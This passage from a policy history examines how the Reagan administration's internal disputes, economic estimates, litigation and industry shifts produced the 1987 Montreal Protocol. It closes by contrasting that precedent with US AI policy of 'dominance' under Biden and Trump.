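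By September, Washington had won most of these points. The State Department's *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* (Sofaer and Negroponte, 1987) lists what members accepted in addition to the ban on importing the chemicals. From the fourth year, they would stop buying goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty. Within five years, they would consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could include electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They also agreed not to sign new deals to finance CFC production in those outside countries.

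A government that stayed out would therefore face closed markets in every member country at once, including the United States, Japan and the European members. The United States could not have made so large a threat alone.

### The case against the treaty in Washington

The proposal met opposition inside the government a few days before the February round. Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer spending a year on the White House staff, wrote a memo asking whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified phasing CFCs down. According to the National Security Archive, he preferred a simple freeze and thought the State Department and the EPA had moved ahead of everyone else. He warned that their present course would lead a conservative administration either to penalise its own industry or to find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party".

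Gigot's point about procedure had some merit. The November instructions had gone through agencies at staff level, without debate among cabinet members. Militello's list of the departments that endorsed them does not include Interior. By May, several agencies had asked for a review by the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. A treaty would require new domestic regulations, which were the council's responsibility.

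Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opponents of binding cuts. His department and the White House science office were the most determined, and officials in the Commerce Department and the budget office also had doubts.

- The Antarctic hole did not yet prove that CFCs were damaging the rest of the ozone layer. Thomas himself was preparing to tell the Senate that his agency's risk assessment had left the hole out of account because nobody knew enough about its cause, according to his draft testimony in the Reagan Library's *330* (1987), although he added that early results from an Antarctic expedition pointed to chlorine. The opponents also distrusted projections of skin cancer deaths that ran as far as 2165, since medicine and people's habits would change.
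- Americans had already made a sacrifice with the 1978 ban. Hodel's department wanted Europe and Japan to match it before anyone scheduled further cuts, or at least wanted the treaty to give the United States credit for it.
- Many countries might not join, and their factories could undo the work of those that did. Hodel argued that a treaty needed wide participation to be worth signing, and that all countries should bear the same burden.
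- Nobody yet knew whether substitutes would be safe or affordable, and some CFCs had military uses for which there was no replacement.

The demand that others match the 1978 ban was the weakest of these. In *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, Negroponte (1987) reminded Shultz that the United States had proposed this four years earlier and that other countries had rejected it. Even after the ban, Americans used more CFCs per person than Europeans. They had also produced most of the CFCs already in the air, which would keep damaging the ozone layer for decades.

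The argument about participation was much stronger, because it described free riding accurately. Benedick thought Interior and the science office were using it to prevent any agreement. He considered wide membership, weighted voting and checks on compliance desirable, but not absolute conditions for signing. If the United States had refused to move until nearly everyone else had, any large producer could have blocked the treaty by doing nothing. The trade measures addressed Hodel's worry better, and his own department supported them.

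### "Personal protection"

The Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May 1987 but reached no decision. In a memo circulated that day, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, had said it was too late for a reversal. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a folder from the files of the president's chief economic adviser.

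Within days, newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested "personal protection" in place of a treaty, meaning that Americans could wear hats and sunglasses and put on lotion. Environmentalists wearing hats, dark glasses and sunblock called for his resignation. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* recounts that the cartoonist Herblock took up the story in June.

Hodel told the conservative weekly *Human Events* that he had not argued that "sunglasses and hats and lotions were the solutions". He said his point was that skin cancer had already risen by 750 per cent over a period when he did not believe CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, which suggested that people were spending more time in the sun. The interview appeared on 20 June, and a copy is in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone (4 of 9)* (1987). *International Treaty Signed, to Save Earth's Protective Ozone* (1988),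 published in the environmentalist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, placed the episode in July, which can't be right, since Hodel was already denying the story in June.

His version is at least plausible. In their talking points for the 20 May meeting, the economic advisers noted that their estimates assumed people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun. They added that such changes could be costly, because people value going outside without covering up. So Hodel's colleagues were treating behaviour as a legitimate question in counting a treaty's benefits. A policy of covering up would not have protected crops or sea life, though. The denial also came too late. The ridicule made his whole group look unserious and the American government look divided in front of the countries it was trying to persuade.

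### Shultz's letter and Meese's reply

On 29 May Negroponte told Shultz that the council was not working well and advised him to write to Meese himself. Shultz did so on 1 June, in a letter that Benedick had helped draft and the State Department (1987) has since released. He wrote that a few agencies were taking positions that would in effect reopen the whole negotiation. A reversal would risk "an embarrassing loss of international credibility". It might also lead to what he considered the worst result for American industry, strict controls at home and none abroad, because a court case or Congress could force the EPA to act alone.

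Shultz proposed that the negotiators continue under the November instructions, and that he, Meese and Thomas take the matter to the president without further delay if anyone on the council had compelling objections.

Meese (1987) replied the next day and courteously declined. Council members had asked about the science, the health effects and the costs, and he wanted every interested cabinet member to be heard before the president decided. He promised to move quickly, with another council meeting on 11 June and a presentation to Reagan straight afterwards. The National Security Archive reads this as a sign that Meese privately sided with Hodel. That may be so, but the chairman of any divided committee could have written much the same letter, and Meese kept to his timetable. His Justice Department also disagreed with Hodel on some of the options presented to Reagan.

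On 9 June, Benedick tallied the agencies' positions on CFC cuts. Interior and the science office would accept a 20 per cent cut only if members voted for it after a scientific review in 1990, and opposed anything further. Staff at the budget office, Commerce and Energy doubted the additional 30 per cent, though he could not tell how strongly. He thought the trade office, the vice-president's office, Justice and the National Security Council staff were leaning towards the State Department's position. The president's economic advisers were sceptical at first but supported a strong treaty in talking points headed *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987).

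### Why the second cut mattered

By now the argument was mostly about the further 30 per cent cut and which voting rule would apply to it. Under one rule, the cut would take place unless two-thirds of members voted to stop it. Under the other, it would take place only if a majority voted for it. Because the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed a second cut, the choice of rule might well have decided whether it happened.

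EPA officials estimated that American users could reduce CFCs by up to 30 per cent with existing methods, such as recycling and substitute products, at around 15 cents a kilogram. A treaty requiring only a 20 per cent cut would therefore give companies little reason to invent anything. A panel of chemists and engineers that the agency had assembled concluded that new chemicals were slow to reach the market because nobody would pay more for them, and that only worldwide regulation would change that. Thomas wanted a firm date for the larger cut so that companies would start work on replacements immediately.

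The opponents could answer that a government should not commit itself to an expensive second step before seeing the evidence for it, which was due in 1990. The State Department replied that the members could still cancel the step. Under the automatic rule, new evidence could lead them to do so, but only if two-thirds of them agreed.

### Reagan's decision

Reagan met the council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." That evening Whitehead sent the president's chief of staff, Howard Baker, a short summary of the State Department's position on each choice.

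The Domestic Policy Council gave Reagan a memorandum with ten questions and recorded which agencies supported each answer. The council was unanimous on five of them, including the freeze and a grace period for developing countries, and divided on the others.

| Question | Who supported what | Reagan's choice |
|---|---|---|
| When should the treaty take effect? | Once the US delegation judged that enough producing and consuming countries had ratified: State, EPA, Defense, Energy, Health. By a fixed formula based on producing countries: Interior, Commerce, Justice, environmental council, science office | The delegation's judgement |
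| Should the United States seek credit for its 1978 ban? | Yes: Interior, environmental council, science office. No: State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy, trade office | No |
| Should there be a 20 per cent cut? | Automatic: EPA, State, Justice, environmental council, Health, Energy, trade office, and for all but one chemical Commerce and Defense. Only by majority vote: Interior. Not scheduled: science office | Automatic |
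| Should a further 30 per cent follow? | Automatic: EPA, State. Only by majority vote: Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, environmental council, trade office. Not scheduled: Commerce, Interior, science office | Automatic |
| Should members restrict trade with outsiders? | Yes: Justice, Interior, science office, EPA, Energy, trade office, Health, State. Only if nothing else would protect US industry: Commerce | Yes |

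Reagan initialled the option that State and the EPA wanted every time, and on the further 30 per cent cut he sided with them against nine other agencies. The National Security Archive slightly overstates this in saying that he turned down everything Interior supported, because Interior also wanted the trade restrictions he approved. The Archive also names the trade office and the budget office among those trying to weaken the treaty, but in the memorandum the trade office looks more like a cautious supporter, and the budget office is not listed beside any of the options.

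The records conflict slightly on the date of the decision. The options memorandum has a stamp showing that Reagan had seen it, with 24 June written in, so he had probably made his choices by then. The White House aide Nancy Risque (1987) then sent him the wording to approve with a cover note, *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum*, dated 25 June. The formal instructions from the White House (1987) have the same date. The Archive dates Reagan's approval of Risque's note to 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the note's own date, and elsewhere gives 26 June as the day the decisions became final. Most likely, he chose on the 24th, his staff wrote up the instructions on the 25th, and the decisions were final by the 26th.

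Hodel's side lost, but his best point became American policy. Risque told Reagan that she had added a sentence to the instructions because of the "strong argument" that a few countries outside the treaty could easily spoil the efforts of those inside it. The sentence said that Reagan expected well above a majority of the main producers and consumers to ratify the treaty before it took effect. This was an aim for the negotiators and did not include the veto over the cuts that Hodel had wanted.

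The White House kept the instructions secret. Staff did not want foreign delegations to learn how divided the cabinet was, and Benedick later suggested that they also wanted to spare Hodel's group further embarrassment. When the State Department needed clearance for Thomas to sign the treaty, the council's executive secretary, Ralph Bledsoe, advised on 1 September that nobody should circulate the president's instructions and that agencies could not reopen anything the president had settled.

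### Montreal

With the domestic debate quiet, the diplomats resumed negotiations, and the heads of the main delegations met at the end of June. On 16 July Whitehead reported to Baker that Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly backed the American position and that Belgium and Denmark were helping privately. But the European Commission still opposed large cuts, which encouraged Japan and the Soviet Union to do the same.

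Days before the final conference, the United States itself put the treaty at risk. Under the existing draft, countries with 40 per cent of world production could block the agreement from taking effect. The administration asked to lower that share to 10 per cent, so that in practice every producing country would have to ratify first. Officials said they wanted to protect American firms from competitors whose governments stayed out. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort* (10 September 1987) called this bad trade policy in place of good environmental policy.

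The demand was consistent with the sentence Risque had added in June, and it was the least hegemonic thing the United States did in the negotiation. The theory expects a dominant state to tolerate some free riders, but Washington proposed waiting for almost all of them to join. Delegates at Montreal settled on a lower bar of eleven ratifications covering two-thirds of world consumption. This still gave the biggest users great weight. The United States and the Community each accounted for about 30 per cent, so if either had stayed out, nearly every other country would have had to join to reach two-thirds.

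Other compromises won over the governments that had resisted. The Soviet Union could add to its 1986 base the output of plants already in its five-year plan. The Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly, provided all twelve joined. The United States had pressed for a freeze without cuts on halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, and it got one. The State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* explained that the United States wanted this because its armed forces needed halons.

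Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Thomas briefed Reagan two days later, and Reagan called the protocol "an historic agreement" in his diary.

### The limits of American leadership

The negotiators got most of what Reagan's June instructions called for, including the freeze, both cuts and the trade article. But Washington had opened in November 1986 by talking of cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the treaty stopped at 50. The difference is partly a matter of timing, since Reagan's instructions kept elimination as the ultimate aim and the reviews left that possible. But the members had not agreed to elimination, and by then even Reagan had not told his delegation to insist on a date for it.

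New measurements led the government to go further. In September 1988, after an international panel had found greater ozone losses than the models predicted, Thomas called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The treaty took effect three months later. In March 1989 the United States and European countries agreed to cut faster. Developing countries objected, citing the price of substitutes and doubts about the science, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

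American leadership was weakest on money. In the 1987 treaty, the United States agreed to pay almost nothing to help other countries. Sofaer and Negroponte told the president that the protocol had the merit of containing no mandatory financial obligations beyond a fair share of the running costs, which they expected to be small. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and promised them technical help, but this offered little to governments that wanted refrigerators for their people and would have to buy ones made with more expensive chemicals.

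In 1990 those governments asked for a fund to cover the extra cost of giving up CFCs. The United States, by then under President George H. W. Bush, resisted at first but changed its position before the members met in London that June. The members set up the fund at that meeting.

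## Why the United States was willing, and how far its power explains the treaty

Reagan had campaigned on cutting regulation, yet in 1987 his government asked all countries to regulate more. Writers on the treaty have attributed this to the treaty's benefits for Americans, a lawsuit, the chemical industry, a network of scientists and Reagan's own skin cancer. Each explanation accounts for some of the evidence but is hard to reconcile with the rest.

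### A hundred to one

On 15 May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, asked the Domestic Policy Council's staff to add a paragraph to its paper for the cabinet. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued those lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, which he valued at $106 billion. Moore called his figures a lower bound because they left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and everything unrelated to health.

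Both of his sums come to about $1.3 million per death avoided. Most of those deaths lay decades ahead, and economists usually value a future benefit less than a present one, so the choice of discount rate matters a great deal. In its own later analysis, the EPA valued a life at $3 million and used a rate of 2 per cent a year, which makes preventing a death 80 years away worth about $615,000 today. At 6 per cent, it would be worth about $28,000.

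Stephen DeCanio worked on the Council's staff in 1986 and 1987, according to the biography in his *Economics of Climate Change* (1997). In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), he writes that officials recognised they could not value risks to future people without making an ethical choice. They adopted a principle of "intergenerational neutrality", which gives a person's welfare the same weight whenever that person is born. DeCanio says that any reasonable comparison then favoured regulation overwhelmingly. The "national interest" in these calculations therefore included Americans who would not be born for decades. The conclusion did not depend entirely on that choice, because the value of the deaths avoided was still about 12 times the cost when the EPA raised the discount rate to 6 per cent.

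Benedick later called the Council's study a major break in the cabinet dispute and said it dismayed the treaty's opponents. The National Security Archive thinks it must also have influenced Reagan. The study probably made it harder to argue that the treaty would be ruinously expensive. But the cabinet was fighting over the second cut, for which the study offered the weakest support. Moore wrote that the further 30 per cent "appears to be economically justified", with a much smaller ratio of benefit to cost. A month later, nine agencies still declined to support making that cut automatic.

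A freeze accounted for most of the expected benefit, and nobody on the council opposed one. Draft EPA testimony from the same month, in the Reagan Library's *Draft Ozone Issue Paper Outline* (1987), estimated that a worldwide freeze would prevent 1.8 million American deaths and a 50 per cent cut 1.9 million. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), published after the treaty was signed, shows the same pattern. Its figures are for the United States only, in billions of 1985 dollars.

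| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| Freeze, then a 20 per cent cut | 3,396 | 12 | 3,384 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 50 per cent | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
| The Montreal limits, including the halon freeze | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same limits, adopted by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The freeze accounts for 93 per cent of the treaty's net benefit. The cuts were still well worth their cost by any ordinary standard, but someone who fully trusted these figures could have settled for Gigot's freeze and lost little.

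### What the United States could gain alone

The EPA included the last row "for comparison purposes only", since the treaty already existed, but the row has since become central to an argument about why the treaty succeeded. The economist Scott Barrett used the comparison in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on it in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from meeting the Montreal limits even if no other country had followed. In his view, ozone was therefore never a true prisoner's dilemma, the trap that the ten equal countries faced in the earlier example. He explains the American refusal of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, by the same reasoning, since its estimated costs to the United States exceeded the benefits.

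Acting alone, the United States would have delayed ozone loss but barely reduced it by 2100. With no controls, the EPA expected the ozone layer to lose 15.7 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2100. With American controls alone, it expected losses of 10.4 per cent and 49 per cent, because other countries' growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals would eventually outweigh the American cut. With the treaty, it expected losses of 1.9 per cent and 1.2 per cent. On the EPA's figures, other countries' participation was worth another $2,202 billion to Americans and cost them nothing extra.

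This gave the United States an excellent reason to want a treaty, but Britain and France had much the same reason. Their people were as vulnerable to skin cancer, yet they argued for waiting. Sunstein suggests that they may not have understood their own costs and benefits. If he is right, the explanation depends on which governments had calculated their costs and benefits and believed the results.

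Politicians also don't always act on their nation's total gain. Magraw (2008) criticised Sunstein's reliance on cost-benefit analysis in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*. In *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, a commenter on the paper objected that nationwide totals are of limited use for predicting what American politicians will do. The gains from ozone protection went to millions of people who would never know that they had avoided a cancer, while the costs fell on a few hundred firms that knew they would bear them. Firms normally win such contests, so something else must have weakened them or changed their minds.

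### A law that demanded a decision

The 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required only that harm to the ozone layer and to health be "reasonably anticipated" before the EPA could act. In October 1980 the agency said in an official notice that CFC emissions were a significant and growing threat and that only substantial reductions would be acceptable in the long run. Reagan won the presidency the next month, and the agency wrote no new rules.

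In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that the agency had a legal duty to act because it had described the danger in those terms. The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a judge approved a timetable. State Department lawyers explained the terms in memos collected with Colson (1987), *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions on the Regulation*. The order required the EPA to decide by a fixed date whether to regulate CFCs, but did not require it to regulate them.

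The government could still legally choose to do nothing, but anyone could challenge that choice in court, and judges would overturn it if they found it "arbitrary and capricious". This test favours the government, and an agency usually passes if it can connect its decision to the facts on its record. But the EPA's record was full of warnings about CFCs. On 4 June 1987 David Colson, a State Department lawyer, endorsed the assessment that a decision to take no action "would not be sustained".

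This changed the choice facing the cabinet. Shultz had warned Meese three days earlier that the United States might end up with strict controls at home and none abroad. An official who cared only about American firms now had a reason to want a treaty, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors. By March, even the Commerce Department, which doubted the cuts, shared Shultz's concern. In the Reagan Library's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987), its officials asked whether enough countries would ratify in time for a protocol to take effect alongside the EPA's rules. At the end of 1986, only six to eight countries had ratified the Vienna Convention.

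The threat was real but weaker than Shultz suggested. Colson's judgement covered a decision to do nothing, and a court that deferred to the agency might well have accepted a weak rule. The deadlines also moved. In May 1987 the EPA and the environmental group jointly asked the court to postpone the proposal to December and the final rule to August 1988. Thomas was preparing to tell the Senate that publishing a domestic proposal during the talks could unsettle them. In March, Benedick had told the Los Angeles Times that action at home must not undercut the negotiations.

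The limits EPA (1987) proposed that December would apply only if the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol and the protocol came into force. The law therefore explains why Washington wanted an agreement and could not postpone the question indefinitely, but not why it held out for a cut of one half when a court might have accepted one fifth.

### Du Pont and the users of CFCs

Du Pont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had fought the ozone theory from the start. In the 1970s a senior Du Pont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1980 makers and users of CFCs founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against further regulation, and it came to represent about 500 American firms. When the environmental group sued the EPA, the Alliance joined the case as a defendant to take part in the settlement talks. In 1986 both Du Pont and the Alliance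 came out in favour of international limits.

Sunstein considers the reasons unclear. He thinks bad publicity was probably one of them, especially because CFCs were not very profitable. He also thinks American producers expected to do better than foreign ones in the market for replacements. European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

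The evidence the EPA gathered in early 1987 supports part of the European theory. A Du Pont representative told the agency's panel of chemists and engineers what prices the company expected. A replacement for CFC-12, used in refrigerators and car air conditioners, would cost $2 to $4 a pound at full production, against about 70 cents for CFC-12. A replacement for CFC-11, used in foam, would cost $1.25 to $2.50, against 60 cents. Du Pont therefore had identified substitutes and needed regulation to sell them. But the substitutes were not secret, and the panel concluded that firms around the world could make them by several methods, so it did not expect a monopoly.

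A rule that covered only American firms would have let foreign factories keep selling the cheaper chemicals. Du Pont warned that participation had to be broad, or production would move to countries outside the agreement.

CFC producers could also profit from the limits before any substitute reached the market. The EPA planned to divide the shrinking American quota among existing producers and importers. As CFCs became scarcer, their price would rise, and the producers would keep the increase. The agency estimated that this would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers to producers by 2000. It considered charging a fee to recover the money, partly because the profits might lead producers to delay substitutes.

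The firms that bought CFCs stood to lose from this, though not equally. Makers of refrigerators and car air conditioners told the EPA's experts that they could accept a more expensive chemical because it was a small part of each machine's cost, but makers of foam insulation said they could not.

The weakness of the industry explanation is that industry was asking for less than the government was. Du Pont supported a freeze, not a 50 per cent cut, and still said that CFCs posed no imminent hazard, so officials who resisted cuts could cite the industry's position. The timing is also a problem for this explanation. When the United States began to press for international controls in 1983, American industry groups objected vigorously, and the government kept to its position. By 1986 the companies were adjusting to a policy they had failed to stop. Their change of mind removed an obstacle, which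 was important in an administration that listened to business.

Industry explains the European side better. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British producer, had great influence on the government. The government and the company both opposed strong controls in 1987. By 1990 the company saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a firm timetable to eliminate CFCs.

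### Scientists and the officials who believed them

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that the treaty owed most to what he called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and have the standing to advise governments. On ozone, the network included atmospheric scientists and officials in the EPA, the State Department and UNEP. An entry on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) makes a similar case, that a coalition of scientists and officials carried the treaty through despite the White House. It disputes the view of Sunstein, who in a newspaper article that year had credited the treaty to Reagan's cost-benefit thinking.

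Considerable evidence supports this. In January 1986 the EPA committed to a programme of workshops on the science and economics of ozone, and UNEP held two that year, in Rome and in Leesburg, Virginia. A large international assessment published in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause heavy losses of ozone. Militello credits the assessment with influencing the Alliance's change of policy.

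Karen Litfin, another political scientist, disagreed with Haas in her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that the science did not determine the political outcome, because the same findings could support either a cautious freeze or deep cuts, and that it mattered who presented them and how. She gave much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", officials who understood the research and framed it as a reason to act before the damage was certain.

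The EPA's treatment of the Antarctic ozone hole fits her argument well. Its risk assessment left the hole out, so the most alarming discovery in the field formally played no part in the American case. Militello concludes that the hole had a negligible effect on the talks, while Sunstein quotes a study's claim that it "dramatically transformed the politics". Both may be right if the hole influenced voters and ministers but not the calculations.

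The timing is harder for Haas's account to explain. In the early 1980s the science was becoming less alarming. Researchers had found that rising levels of other gases, such as carbon dioxide and methane, might offset some of the damage from CFCs, and world use of CFCs had stopped growing for a while. In 1982 members of an American delegation said they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew now. Yet in 1983 the United States began to press other countries for controls. Sunstein links the change to the arrival of a new head at the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, in place of Anne Gorsuch, whom Reagan had chosen to cut the agency back.

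The British government kept resisting cuts even after British scientists discovered the ozone hole. Unlike their British counterparts, the American officials who accepted the science had a statute that allowed them to act on a reasonable expectation of harm, and a court that was waiting for their answer.

### Reagan's own part

Surgeons removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987, and the National Security Archive notes that some scholars think this may have increased his interest in the treaty. Only the 1985 operation could have influenced him, because the second came at the end of July 1987, about five weeks after he had made his decisions about it. The idea is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it.

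People who argued the case to Reagan remembered other reasons. Thomas and Whitehead defended a strong treaty at the cabinet meeting on 18 June. Benedick credited Shultz's "personal and behind-the-scenes interventions". Shultz recalled in the *Washington Post* in 2015 that Reagan had treated the treaty as an insurance policy. By his account, Reagan did not try to persuade those who doubted the science, and asked them only to agree that the result would be a catastrophe if the scientists were right. Shultz was writing almost thirty years later, in an article urging Republicans to act on climate change, so the story suited his purpose. But it fits the formal instructions, which combined firm cuts with regular reviews of the science.

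*Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (Physics Today, 2012) summarises Sunstein's account, in which Reagan saw past the ridicule of the scientists and recognised the benefit of preventing cancers. The Archive, which published the papers, calls the days between the meeting and the decision "something of a mystery". It also notes that congressional hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had left conservatives in the administration weak that month.

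Reagan's personal influence is clearest in the automatic 30 per cent cut, which only the State Department and the EPA wanted in that form. A different president with the same cabinet would almost certainly have sent Benedick to Montreal with an offer, but probably a weaker one.

### Was the United States a hegemon on ozone?

In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. More than half of American consumption went into spray cans, and the 1978 ban cut that use by about 95 per cent. By 1987 the American share of world consumption had fallen to about 30 per cent, level with the European Community's. According to UNEP, North America, Europe and Japan together consumed about 80 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

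The power that mattered most for ozone was the ability to ruin the treaty by continuing to make CFCs, and the United States was not alone in having it, since another producer was its equal. The US lead in CFCs had also been much larger in the 1970s, when it did less abroad to protect the ozone layer. If its share of CFCs had determined its policy, it should have led international action in 1977 and followed other countries in 1987.

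The American figures easily meet the supply condition. The EPA estimated that if the United States acted alone, the benefit to Americans would be 65 times the cost. In the theory, a state that pays for a public good gets it. But the United States could pay for its own cuts and still lose the ozone layer a few decades later, because it did not control the factories causing the remaining damage. The condition therefore holds for delaying the harm, but lasting protection required other countries to make cuts too.

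A state with such a large margin should also tolerate free riders. The spray-can ban of 1978 fits this prediction, but the rules of 1987 do not, because Washington tied its own cuts to the treaty taking effect and for a time wanted almost every producer to join first. This was sensible bargaining, since an unconditional promise would have given other countries less reason to sign, but a benevolent hegemon would not have set such conditions.

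The 1990 dispute over money is even harder to reconcile with the figures. The EPA estimated that other countries' participation was worth over $2 trillion to Americans. The fund that developing countries asked for was, by Sunstein's account, initially $400 million, and several rich countries were to share the bill. A government that believed its own estimate would have agreed at once, but the Bush administration resisted for months. Officials probably did not take the estimate literally, and the government probably did not act as a single decision-maker weighing national gains.

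There was some reason to be wary of the numbers. Sunstein also cites worldwide estimates based on a 1997 Canadian study, which covers the years to 2060. They put the number of skin cancer deaths prevented by the treaty at 333,500, while the EPA expected up to 3.7 million extra deaths in the United States alone among people born before 2075. Much of the gap probably comes from the EPA's longer period, since it followed those people until 2165. The Canadian figures give total benefits of about $1,130 billion and costs of $235 billion, so a single state would need a little over a fifth of the world's benefit to gain from paying the whole bill. The United States might just have met that test, and the United States and the Community together would have met it comfortably. On the more cautious estimate, then, ozone looks like a good that a small group supplies.

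Sunstein adds that many countries cut their CFC use earlier and further than the treaty required, which raises the question of whether they needed it. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, an economic study of about 30 countries over 13 years, estimates that without the protocol CFC production would have tripled over the following fifty years. It finds that a country's production tends to start falling only when income reaches about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars. Rich countries might eventually have reduced their use without a treaty. The growth would have come from poorer countries, which had less reason to worry because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. They joined because of the extra years to comply, the fund, and the risk of losing trade.

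### Power, interest and knowledge

Political scientists, including Ian Rowlands and Oran Young, often sort explanations of such agreements by whether they rest on power, interests or knowledge. In Young's account, a government can lead by using its resources to pressure others, by brokering a deal, or by supplying the ideas behind it. American officials did all three between 1985 and 1987, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, also did much of the brokering.

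Power alone does not easily explain the years before that. The United States was just as rich and had just as large a market in 1984, when the talks were deadlocked. Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is one of the standard histories, calls the early attempts at international cooperation "an unmitigated failure". He thinks the most important cause of the 50 per cent cut was a group of activist American officials, who put forward an extreme position and kept to it for months against opposition at home and abroad. On this view, a faction within the government was willing, and it managed to commit the United States as a whole.

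Interests explain why the faction could win. Its opponents could not show that the treaty would cost much, the largest producer had stopped fighting, and the courts had made doing nothing risky. Knowledge gave the officials their case and, through the EPA, much of their standing in the government.

American power still mattered. Norway, Sweden and Canada, all members of the Toronto Group, had wanted international controls at least as early as the United States, and just as sincerely. But they could not have closed a market large enough to worry Japanese exporters, or sent scientists and ambassadors to lobby in dozens of capitals at once. The talks began to move when the United States took up the cause, though it could not dictate the result and settled for about half the cut it had first proposed.

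## Dominance as the aim of US AI policy since 2023

In 1987 the United States used no more CFCs than the European Community did, but it still persuaded most other producers to accept deep cuts. In AI, the US government describes the country as the world leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware performance, and models, on its web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy the Trump White House released in July 2025. Neither president in office since 2023 has used that position to propose binding international limits on frontier AI. Joe Biden's officials sought voluntary cooperation on safety while trying to keep China behind. Trump's officials have rejected much of that cooperation and made the lead itself their declared aim.

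### What the government means by dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order making it American policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The stated purposes were a more competitive economy, a safer country and human flourishing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines artificial intelligence but does not define dominance.

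Later documents make the meaning of dominance clearer. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, begins with a statement by Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A race ends when someone wins, but Trump was describing a permanent lead. In the announcement that the White House (2025) issued with the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, wanted to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology".

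Dominance therefore means both having more capable AI than every rival and having other countries depend on American AI. The United States could achieve one without the other. If an American laboratory built the world's best model and kept it secret, no other country would depend on it. Ministries around the world could also come to depend on an American model that was slightly worse than a rival's.

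Dominance is a gap between one country and the rest, and it can grow without any international agreement. This differs from leading other countries into an agreement, as the United States did on ozone. In 1987 American negotiators judged their success by what other governments agreed to give up, and the United States gave up the same things on the same schedule. The two aims can be compatible, since a treaty that froze every country at its present level of AI would preserve the American lead, but neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has proposed one.

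Trump's officials do want other countries to follow them. On the same web page, the government describes turning its advantage into "an enduring global alliance", mainly by exporting American AI to allies and partners. It also wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that discuss AI rules, and to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". This differs from free riding in the economists' sense, because Washington can deny access by refusing to license chip sales.

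The think tank Chatham House (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* that many countries already had an alternative to contracts with American suppliers. Chinese companies were giving away strong models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which a government worried about its sovereignty might prefer.

Biden had defined leadership more broadly, to include inventing safeguards and promoting them abroad, which is close to what the United States did on ozone. In his order of October 2023, he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes".

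### Biden's voluntary agreements

Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry, to make developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold was several times the estimated computation used to train the largest models then available. It was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because officials worried that such models could help people make pathogens. Companies had to describe how they protected a model's weights and give the results of their safety tests.

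This was a legal duty, but it only required companies to report, so a company whose tests went badly could still release the model without breaking any rule.

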